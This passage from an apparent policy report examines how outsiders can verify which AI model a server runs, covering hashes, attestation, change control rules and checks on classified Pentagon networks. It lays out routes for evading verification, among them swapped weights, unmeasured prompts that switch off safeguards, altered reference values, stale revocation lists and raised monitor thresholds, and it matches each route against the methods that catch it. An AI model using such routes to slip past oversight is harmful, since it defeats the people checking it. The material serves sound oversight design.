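The same can happen in the firmware beneath the model. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) released fixes for TDX firmware flaws that it rated as highly severe. A server without the update still has a genuine Intel chip and can still produce a genuine report, so the verifier has to raise the lowest firmware version it accepts. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022. The software that checks the reports needs updates too. Also on 11 August, Intel (2026) fixed a fault in its verification library, which could return too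 little detail for customers to judge a machine's security.

For the model itself, the remedy is a short list of versions that are still allowed, each with an expiry date. The auditor should be able to withdraw a version without the provider's consent. Entries in a transparency log can't be deleted, so a withdrawal is recorded as a new entry, and the verifier needs a recent copy of the log to see it. Short expiry periods limit the damage from an outdated copy, but they also raise the risk that a late renewal stops a compliant service. A benefits office might therefore accept an expiry period of a week, compared with 24 hours for Meta's signatures.

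### People who skip the check or control it

Many checks fail because nobody carries them out regularly, as in most American election offices, or because nobody tests them, as with the faulty ES&S script. Apple's and Meta's software won't connect without a valid report, so nobody has to remember to check. The ministry can also run monthly drills, in which a security officer deliberately connects a server with the wrong model and sees whether the alarm reaches someone who acts on it.

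The party under examination may also control the reference values. Suppose a ministry's own staff maintain the file of approved hashes. If someone replaces an approved hash with the hash of an unaudited model, a server running that model will pass every check. A second organisation should regularly compare the file with the copy signed by the auditor, which would reveal the change at once. The auditor must also be independent, since a provider could look for one willing to approve almost anything. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

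A government could also order a chip maker to certify a key for a false machine, or order a log operator to sign a false history. Most defences against tampering assume that the chip maker is honest, and Rezabek and colleagues say they do not try to defend against a dishonest one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes confidential computing services as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators, so the verifier often relies on two companies. The second company adds little protection if one government can give orders to both. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, as are the largest cloud providers, so this problem matters most when the US government is under suspicion.

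A rewritten log is easier to expose than a false chip certificate, because witnesses in several countries, or readers who kept old copies, would notice the change. A false certificate doesn't contradict any earlier record. However, a mathematical proof that the model produced the answer doesn't depend on any chip maker.

### Which method covers which route

The table assumes that the verifier uses each method properly and has the reference value from the auditor, unless noted for a particular route.

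| Route | Hash check | Attestation | Proof of the answer | Test on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loads other weights on the checked server | Yes, if the operator does not control the checking software | Yes, if the report covers the weights | Yes | Large changes affecting many answers |
| Someone tampers with the hardware | Only if staff hash the disk on another computer | No | Yes | Large changes affecting many answers |
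| Prompt, adapter or filter outside the measurement | Only if the manifest lists it | No | Only if the commitment covers it | Some, such as a prompt that switches off safeguards |
| Tool or database gives the model slanted material | No | Only if the record includes the tool's results | Only if the verifier sees the model's full input | Rarely |
| Router sends some requests elsewhere | No | Yes, if users encrypt to the attested key | Yes, if every answer needs a proof | Only if the sample includes enough of those requests |
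| Undeclared second machine | No | Only where the receiving system requires signed answers | Only where the receiving system requires proofs | Only if the verifier obtains its answers |
| Old approved version returns | Only if the auditor has withdrawn its hash | Only if the verifier refuses old versions | Only if the verifier refuses the old commitment | Poorly, because related versions answer alike |
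| Nobody runs the verifier | No | No | No | No |
| Checked party changes the reference value | No | No | No | Large changes, if the trusted copy comes from the auditor |
| Government compels the chip maker | Yes, if staff hash the disk on another computer | No | Yes | Large changes affecting many answers |
| Government compels the log operator | Yes, with the auditor's own copy of the hash | Yes, with the auditor's own copy of the hash | Yes, with the auditor's own copy of the commitment | Large changes affecting many answers |

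## Which changes should trigger a new audit?

A list of allowed versions keeps unaudited models off a server only if someone decides, for each new release, whether the old audit still covers it. Auditors can't repeat the full audit every time, because even the lightest audit takes weeks, and a provider may change a prompt, a filter or the server software several times in that period.

Three changes made Anthropic's Claude Code worse in spring 2026, on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. A three-week audit begun on 1 March would have ended on 21 March, before the second and third changes, and its first three days of tests would have described settings that new users no longer got. A rule that required a new three-week audit after each change would have meant 63 days of auditing for changes made over 43 days, while a rule that required an audit only when the model's weights changed would have required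 none. Anthropic presumably made other changes in those weeks that it never had reason to explain.

### Change control

Engineers in other fields handle this with change control, a procedure in which somebody decides how much checking each change needs before it goes live. For an AI model it could work like this:

1. The auditor signs a baseline, which is the hash of each part of the serving configuration it examined.
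2. Whoever wants a change describes it, gives the reason and lists the parts it affects.
3. Someone else classifies the change, which settles how much testing it needs.
4. The testers report their results, and a named person approves or refuses.
5. The auditor computes new reference values from the tested files.
6. The provider adds a log entry with the old and new values, the class and the approver.
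7. The operator keeps the earlier version, so that it can go back if the new one fails and a court can rerun old cases.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, encourages US agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the previous version if the new one falls short.

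Change control usually depends on staff filling in a form, but hashes and attestation can make registering a change a condition for running the model. Suppose an engineer edits the system prompt of a ministry's assistant without registering the change. If the prompt is part of the measured image, the measurement will no longer match an approved value when the server next starts, and the caseworkers' software will stop sending cases to the assistant. If the server instead signs the prompt's hash with each answer, the assistant keeps running, but anyone who checks the records can see when the prompt changed. If the engineer alters the weights on the disk, dm-verity makes the read fail.

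If the server reads its prompt from an unmeasured settings file, edits to the prompt take effect without any check detecting them. Attestation also can't show whether people classified a change correctly. If someone registers a new model as a minor update, it still starts normally, so it matters a lot who classifies changes.

### Who decides under existing rules

| Rules | Who classifies the change | What follows | Position in late 2026 |
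|---|---|---|---|
| US voting machines (Election Assistance Commission) | The manufacturer proposes, a laboratory reviews, the commission decides | Written approval for a minor change; new tests and a new certificate for a modification | In use, voluntary for manufacturers |
| AI medical devices in the US (FDA) | The FDA approves a plan in advance, and the manufacturer judges whether a change fits it | No new submission if it fits; normally a new one if it does not | In force |
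| Cloud services for US agencies (FedRAMP) | The provider | Usually a notice, before or after the change | Phasing in until mid-2027 |
| High-risk AI in the EU (AI Act) | The provider | A new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" | Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| AI used by US agencies (OMB) | The agency | Reassessment under the agency's own procedure | In force, but not binding on intelligence agencies |

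The voting-machine rules give outsiders the most say. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2022), a marked-up revision, separates minor changes from modifications. A minor software change must not alter the vote-counting logic, and a laboratory must be able to review it in less than about 100 hours. No change is minor if it has a "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and compliance. The laboratory judges this for itself and can reclassify a proposed minor change as a modification. When it endorses a change as minor, it sends the commission the new hashes and trusted build, so the reference values match the updated software.

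A modification needs tests of the changed parts, everything they affect, and the whole system working together. In January 2026 the commission approved a minor change to the ClearVote 2.5 system. A notice from the same month still treated version 3.0 of the manual as current, and in its March vote the commission adopted only the companion manual for laboratories.

The pace would be harder to sustain for AI, but still possible. A provider that made one minor change a week, each taking the full 100 hours to review, would need two or three full-time reviewers.

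The FDA, which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes before a manufacturer makes them. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it on more scans, as long as each new version meets the accuracy targets in the plan. Using the software to look for a different disease would normally need a new submission. An AI auditor could likewise approve a type of prompt edit in advance and set the test score that the model has to reach after each edit.

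The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help authorities examine asylum applications, but their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the same company would decide whether a change was substantial and then assess the result.

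FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US agencies, has deliberately given providers more freedom. Its proposal, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, argued that an authorisation includes the authority to make most changes without asking first. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the version launched in June, sorts changes by type:

- Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
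- Adaptive changes need a notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them.
- Transformative changes need notices 30 and 10 business days beforehand, and more afterwards.
- A change to the class of the certification itself needs a new assessment.

FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an approved AI service, provided that this exposes no federal data to new services. An agency might therefore hear about a new model two weeks after it was added. Training on federal data counts as a transformative change. This classification suits data security rules, but it leaves the model's behaviour largely unexamined. Providers must record how they classified each change and show FedRAMP the records on request. The rules already apply to new applicants on the programme's newer track, and the last grace period on the older track ends in June 2027. FedRAMP's *Delivering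 Significant Change* (2026) says the rules will stay valid until the end of 2028.

For AI that agencies use themselves, the definition that best fits the problem is in OMB memorandum M-25-21. It defines a significant modification as an update or a change in how people use the system that alters its impact so much that earlier evaluations or documents would mislead users, overseers or the people affected. Agencies must plan in advance how they will reassess a high-impact system after such a change, and their monitoring must be able to detect changes after deployment. The memorandum presumes that AI used as a principal basis for asylum decisions is high-impact.

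The agency makes the judgement, though, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. An agency can also conclude that a use is not high-impact, in which case these duties do not apply. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact.

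An agency can't classify a change that nobody reports. OMB tells agencies only to "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures about language models. It advises them to avoid demanding a vendor's weights where practicable, but this still allows hash checks, because the agency needs only the hash. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A firm duty to give notice would fit in the standard contract terms of the GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. The GSA's AI-specific rules took effect on 19 October, as Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

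### Testing the possible triggers

Accountants have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent for deciding when to recertify a system. Each obvious candidate for such a threshold fails in some cases.

One option is to require a new audit whenever a hash changes. This catches even the smallest edit to anything the hash covers, such as a few altered weights. But it also requires a new audit when a file is repacked without changing the model, and it misses changes to a database the model searches or to what officials use the answers for.

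**A measured change in behaviour** seems the most sensible trigger because behaviour is what people care about, but tests can miss small edits like Liu and Tsai's and backdoors that only a rare phrase activates. Detecting even ordinary changes takes large tests. If the audited version answers 2% of test prompts harmfully, auditors need about 900 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a rise to 2.5% takes about 11,000 per version.

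One option is to require a new audit whenever a model receives new training or new access. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developers did not intend, and a new tool lets it do things it could not do before. But this rule would not cover changes to prompts, filters or number formats, even when a new prompt switches off the model's safeguards.

**A new use** should trigger a new audit, because a model audited for summarising files may be unsafe for recommending decisions. Uses often change without announcement. For example, caseworkers who at first read both the summary and the file may, under pressure, start reading only the summary.

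**Elapsed time.** Audits on fixed dates are the hardest of these triggers to evade because they don't depend on anyone reporting a change. However, a change made the day after an audit could go unreviewed until the next one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as a company's governance, reviews after major events such as releases, and automated monitoring for settings that change constantly.

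Under the voting-machine rules, the commission can also order new tests of an unchanged system if newly discovered threats show that the original tests were inadequate. AI rules should likewise allow a new audit of an unchanged model when researchers find a new way around its safeguards.

The triggers work better in combination. A changed hash can require that the change be classified, rather than an audit, and the class can then determine which tests to run. A change in use should also require classification, even if every hash still matches. A yearly date and newly discovered threats can trigger an audit whether or not anything has changed. Testers should compare each new version with the audited one as well as with the version just before it. If a rule allows each update to lower the score on a safety test by one point, twelve monthly updates could lower it by twelve points without breaking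 the rule.

### Four changes to one assistant

For example, a ministry might use an AI assistant to summarise asylum files and draft assessments for caseworkers. The auditor would sign separate hashes for the assistant's weights, prompt, filters and server software, and keep 900 private test cases. The ministry or the provider could propose how to classify a change, but the auditor would decide, as the laboratory and the commission do for voting machines.

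| Change | Hashes that change | Class | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit that limits summaries to 200 words | Prompt | Limited test | The exact edit; results on the private cases with the old and new prompts | Attestation of the new prompt; a review of live summaries from the first week |
| 8-bit weights, instead of 16-bit, for new chips | Weights and server software | Partial re-audit | A conversion record that the auditor has reproduced; every safety test, run on the new chips | Attestation from the new servers; withdrawal of the old value if the old servers retire |
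| Urgent filter patch to stop the assistant revealing other applicants' files | Filters | Emergency | Proof that the patch stops the leak; a short test on ordinary cases; approval from two organisations | Full tests within 14 days, or the approval expires |
| New base model | Nearly all | New audit | A full audit of the new model with the ministry's own prompt, filters and tools | A gradual introduction, with the old version ready to return |

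The prompt edit could cause problems even though it looks harmless, as the similar line in Claude Code did. A shorter summary might leave out the one detail that decides a claim. An edit's class depends on its content, not its length. A line telling the model to treat late disclosure as a sign of dishonesty would change how the ministry judges people, so it would need a re-audit even though the weights were unchanged.

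The auditor has to rerun all the safety tests on the model in the new number format, because a compressed model can keep its accuracy but stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. The re-audit is only partial because the auditor doesn't need to repeat the tests of the ministry's procedures. While old and new servers run side by side, the verifier has to accept either of two values for the weights.

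Change control breaks down most easily with urgent patches, because waiting may do more harm than a bad patch. FedRAMP lets providers make any significant change in an emergency and supply the paperwork afterwards. The Election Assistance Commission is stricter. It lets a manufacturer skip testing before an election only if the state's chief election official confirms that the change is necessary and a laboratory confirms that there is no time to finish the tests. The manufacturer must still have the change tested after the election.

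The ministry's emergency procedure should be just as narrow, or it will become the easiest way to bring in a different model. It could allow changes to filters, security fixes to the server software and a return to an earlier version that the auditor still approves, but never new weights. The log entry should appear before the patch goes live. The caseworkers' software can enforce the 14-day limit automatically by rejecting the temporary hash once it expires. The later tests matter too, because a filter written in a hurry might block genuine accounts of violence, which are common in asylum files.

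Hardly any of the old evidence carries over to a new base model. A higher score on public benchmarks does not replace an audit, because the new model may follow the ministry's prompt differently or be easier to misuse. The ministry therefore has to keep running the old version for the weeks or months that the audit takes. OMB tells agencies to ensure that the components they need to operate an AI system remain available for as long as necessary, and the contract should set a minimum period for this. If the provider could retire the audited model at a month's notice and the audit took three months, the ministry would have either an unaudited model or none for two months.

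## Who can check a model on a classified or air-gapped network?

A ministry that handles asylum claims can invite an outside auditor to sign its reference values and classify its changes. A military or intelligence agency usually can't do this as easily, because its sensitive work runs on classified networks that few outsiders may enter. Some of these networks are air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

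### How commercial models reach the Pentagon

The department runs commercial models in two separate settings. One is GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These products are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's top level for sensitive unclassified data.

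Classified work runs at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026, names eight companies that will supply AI for this work: SpaceX (which owns Grok's developer), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. GenAI.mil and the classified networks differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels, so a model's approval for GenAI.mil does not show which version a classified system runs.

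The list does not include Anthropic, although its models were on these networks early. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers.

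In late 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, after a deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

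On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, under a different, broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the second designation will stay in place indefinitely and that appeals could last years.

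Without waiting for the courts, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other vendors by 10 September and expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The 90% figure comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

### Who can change a deployed model

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Once Anthropic has delivered the model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model also does not change by itself, so updating it means replacing it with a new one. The government no longer disputes that Anthropic lacks such access.

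The appeals court relied instead on the point that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The judges wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Both courts could be right about the facts. Matching hashes would show that nobody had altered the weights since delivery, but only tests of each new release can show what the vendor trained into it.

Neither case dealt with the opposite risk, that the department itself could run something other than the model it received. Forethought's coups report describes this risk, and Anthropic would have no way to notice if this happened.

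### What is known about the contracts

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. The table compares that account, last updated in March, with the facts about Claude Gov in the California order.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs its own safety filters and keeps full control of them |
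| What the provider can see | No prompts | Cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop", with no details of what they see |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can only supply a new model | OpenAI can update its filters |
| Tests | Cloud firms and the department test each new model before use | Department policy requires tests before use in autonomous weapons |
| Limits on use | Contract bans on two uses | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons |

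OpenAI's arrangement may let the provider notice misuse, but it also lets the provider change part of the system. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An update to OpenAI's filters could presumably count as such a change, and the department would then need a hash of the filters to detect one.

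Outsiders know much less about the other contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. All four agreements have a clause under which the company and the department exchange information. Only one of the documents, OpenAI's, reflects a classified deployment.

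Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one document in the release refers to a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. There is no evidence that the department received such a model, but auditors of the public ChatGPT would miss a version tuned to refuse less.

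### Why the usual checks weaken

A provider that sees no prompts or answers cannot rerun a sample of requests on its own copy of the model. It also cannot tell whether the operator has changed the system prompt or retrained a copy.

Checking a model by its answers requires a trusted copy for comparison, and the public model is a poor substitute if the deployed one has been tuned. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A tester who used the commercial model as the reference would wrongly flag a server running Claude Gov as having a swapped model. If the tester allowed for such differences, a real swap might go undetected.

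Auditors need clearance to examine the tuned version. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. An audit firm that started the same process now would finish in about June 2028 if its vetting took as long.

On an air-gapped network, verifiers also can't use the online services that Intel and NVIDIA run to check attestation reports, and the operator's own staff are best placed to tamper with the chips.

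### Thirty days to deploy

There is also little time to check a model. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. The target may be hard to meet even without an audit, since the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

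Testing could start before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the NSA decide which advanced models count as "covered frontier models" and set up a voluntary review before developers publish them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that parts of the government will get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. With the 30 days after release, testers would have about two months, roughly enough for a light audit.

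The review is voluntary, and an NSA official did not name the companies that had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It also covers the version of the model that the public will get, so if the provider then tunes that model for military use, the weights and their hash change, and the test results apply only in part. The reviewers should therefore hash the files they test, and the provider should supply a record of the conversion or training that turned those files into the tuned ones.

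### What still works inside the network

Most of the machinery in a hash check or an attestation needs no outside connection while it runs. A classified network could check a new model like this:

1. The auditor hashes the tuned model's files, signs the manifest, and sends it to the network's import station by a different route from the files.
2. At the station, two members of staff scan the files, check the provider's signature, recompute every hash and compare the results with the auditor's manifest. If the manifest is missing, the import fails.
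3. The files cross into the network over a link that carries data only inwards. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about 2 hours 13 minutes.
4. When a server starts, a local verifier, on a computer that the servers' administrators do not control, runs the usual attestation checks with certificates and reference values stored inside the network.
5. The verifier adds the report to an append-only log, together with the nonce, the certificates and the lists it used.

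Staff must first import the data the verifier would normally fetch online, including the chip makers' root certificates, a certificate for each chip, the lists of revoked keys, the minimum firmware versions, and NVIDIA's signed hashes for its GPU components. An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware, so they must also import new certificates before each firmware update, or healthy servers will fail the check.

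The verifier also needs a clock that the operator cannot set. Revocation lists carry dates, and an administrator who turned the clock back could make an old list look current.

### What old revocation lists cost

If a chip maker revokes a stolen key, an air-gapped verifier keeps accepting the key until it receives the next revocation list. The table is based on the assumption that staff need three days to review each list and move it onto the network.

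| Staff collect lists | Longest time a revoked key still passes | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 4 days | 3.5 days |
| Every 7 days | 10 days | 6.5 days |
| Every 30 days | 33 days | 18 days |
| Every 90 days | 93 days | 48 days |

Old lists of firmware versions have the same effect. Intel released its latest TDX fixes on 11 August 2026. Suppose a network had collected its lists on 1 August and planned the next collection for 1 November. Unless staff raised the minimum version by hand, the verifier would have accepted unpatched servers until 4 November, 85 days after the fixes came out.

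The operator also has to decide what the verifier should do if a list expires before a new one arrives. If the verifier rejects everything, a late delivery can shut down a system that soldiers depend on. If it keeps using the old list, an operator can keep a stolen key working by delaying deliveries. A reasonable compromise is a short grace period, with an automatic notice to someone outside the operator's chain of command.

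Collecting revocation lists weekly seems a sensible default, with urgent revocations sent by hand. Storing reports reduces the damage further, because the verifier can check all the old ones against each new list. If a list includes a chip whose reports passed in March, inspectors learn late which answers to doubt, but they could not learn this at all if the reports had been discarded.

### Who should hold the reference values

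If the department keeps the only list of approved hashes, an official who swaps a model can change the list too. Someone else has to hold a copy, and the candidates all have drawbacks:

| Holder | Why it might work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared auditor | Computes the values from the files it tested | The department may choose and pay the auditor, and the government can withdraw the clearance |
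| Inspector general, the department's internal watchdog | Already works inside the department, with access to secrets | The president can dismiss an inspector general |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Works for Congress, not the president | Needs cleared technical staff, and cooperation from the agency |
| Congressional committees | Control the budget and can demand documents | Have few technical staff and much other business |
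| Courts | Can order an agency to produce evidence | Act only when someone brings a case, and often defer on national security |
| Provider | Knows exactly what it delivered | Wants to keep the contract and cannot see the network |

The Anthropic case shows the problem with relying on courts. The appeals court declined to suspend the label earlier in the year and stressed that it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

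The case also shows why the provider should not be the only holder. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company in that position may hesitate to report that its customer is running the wrong model.

It would be safer to divide control of the approved hashes among the auditor, the GAO and the provider. Each could keep a copy, and the local verifier could accept a new list only if two of the three had signed it. An official would then have to persuade two organisations to approve a substitute model. Keeping the hashes is easy, because each one takes up only 32 bytes and the holder doesn't have to see the model. Visiting the servers or reading the logs would still require full clearance.

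### Committing in public to a secret model

Congress or a court may not get access to a secret system until years after a decision. A public commitment, the kind of salted hash that fixes a value without revealing it, lets them confirm then that nobody has altered the evidence:

1. When a model goes into service, the agency logs one public commitment to its weights, prompts, filters and server measurement.
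2. It gives the salt and a copy of the files to a cleared holder outside the agency, such as the GAO. At a terabyte per version, a dozen versions a year take up 12 TB, which fits on a few disks.
3. Years later, a committee or judge obtains both and checks them against the published value.
4. Experts compare the server measurement with the stored attestation reports, which show what the servers loaded on particular dates.

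Without the last step, the check would show only that the agency had stored the right files. If the files or the salt are missing, the committee should treat the check as failed, because otherwise an agency could avoid a bad result by losing them.

Publishing a new value for each release would reveal how often a secret system changes. The agency can hide this by publishing one value on the first of every month, whether or not the system has changed. The value could be the root of a Merkle tree with 1,024 leaves, where a few leaves hold real commitments and the rest hold random numbers. To prove later that a commitment was in the tree, the agency would reveal ten hashes, which would disclose nothing about the other leaves.

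### Secrecy, speed and freedom from vendors

Officials can give good reasons for keeping outsiders away from these systems. Test results may reveal what a weapon or surveillance programme can do, and an adversary who knew the exact model could practise attacks on it. But these are reasons to limit who sees the evidence, and the methods above work within that limit because a local verifier sends nothing out and the monthly value reveals nothing about the model.

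The department's most emphatic reason is speed. Its January memorandum says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and lists testing, certification and approvals to operate among the "blockers" to remove. Speed is a serious objection to a three-month audit of every release, but a weak one to checking hashes at import, since a modern server can read and hash a terabyte in minutes.

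The memorandum also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a hash check required only by a department directive, which is a strong argument for putting the check into law.

Independence from vendors is the reason that fits best with verification. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wants several, because the leading company changes every month. Each extra vendor adds releases, number formats and filters, so staff will need an orderly list of approved values to know what they have. An agency that measures its models at start-up can also tell at once whether a vendor has altered one, as the White House memorandum requires.

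That memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing AI systems, including "conformity verification". The Arms Control Association dates the memorandum to 6 June, so the methods were due in early October. The memorandum does not define "conformity verification". The term may mean checking that a deployed system is the one testers approved, which would make this the closest thing to a federal requirement for the checks described here. However, officials need to publish the methods only "where appropriate".

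### What critics want

Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth in July that Congress had received no meaningful details of how the department tests these systems or guards against misuse. Warren (2026) asked for the full terms of all eight agreements, the safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the tests that compare different providers' models. She did not ask how the department knows that the model it tested is the one now running, so honest answers to all ten of her questions would not rule out a substitution.

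*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House is working with companies on secret safety measures and that some lawmakers have criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI, with the legal status of federal records. These logs would record officials' questions and the answers they received, but they wouldn't identify the model that answered unless each entry contained the hash of the serving configuration in a statement signed by the hardware. Forethought says companies' contracts often forbid them to retain data, in which case they can't keep the logs themselves.

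Another proposal, from Forethought, is software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Claude Gov's monitor already did part of this by giving prompts a risk score. The proposal would also require someone outside the chain of command to read such scores. On an air-gapped network, this would take either a cleared official working inside the network or a link that carries only flags out. The operator would run the flagging software, so the approved measurement has to include it. Otherwise an official could raise the threshold until nothing triggered a flag.

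Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. This would help with the gap in the table above, because holding a hash is easy but running a verifier and reading its logs takes trained, cleared people. Forethought suggests attaching such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. It concedes that some of its rules may slow AI adoption, and it prefers safeguards that do not significantly reduce what the government can do. Import checks and stored reports easily meet that standard, but full audits of every tuned model might not.

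Its plan to let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress covers problems that the technical methods can't, such as an undeclared second machine or a server case that someone opened after hours. On a classified network, a technician may be the only person who could report either.
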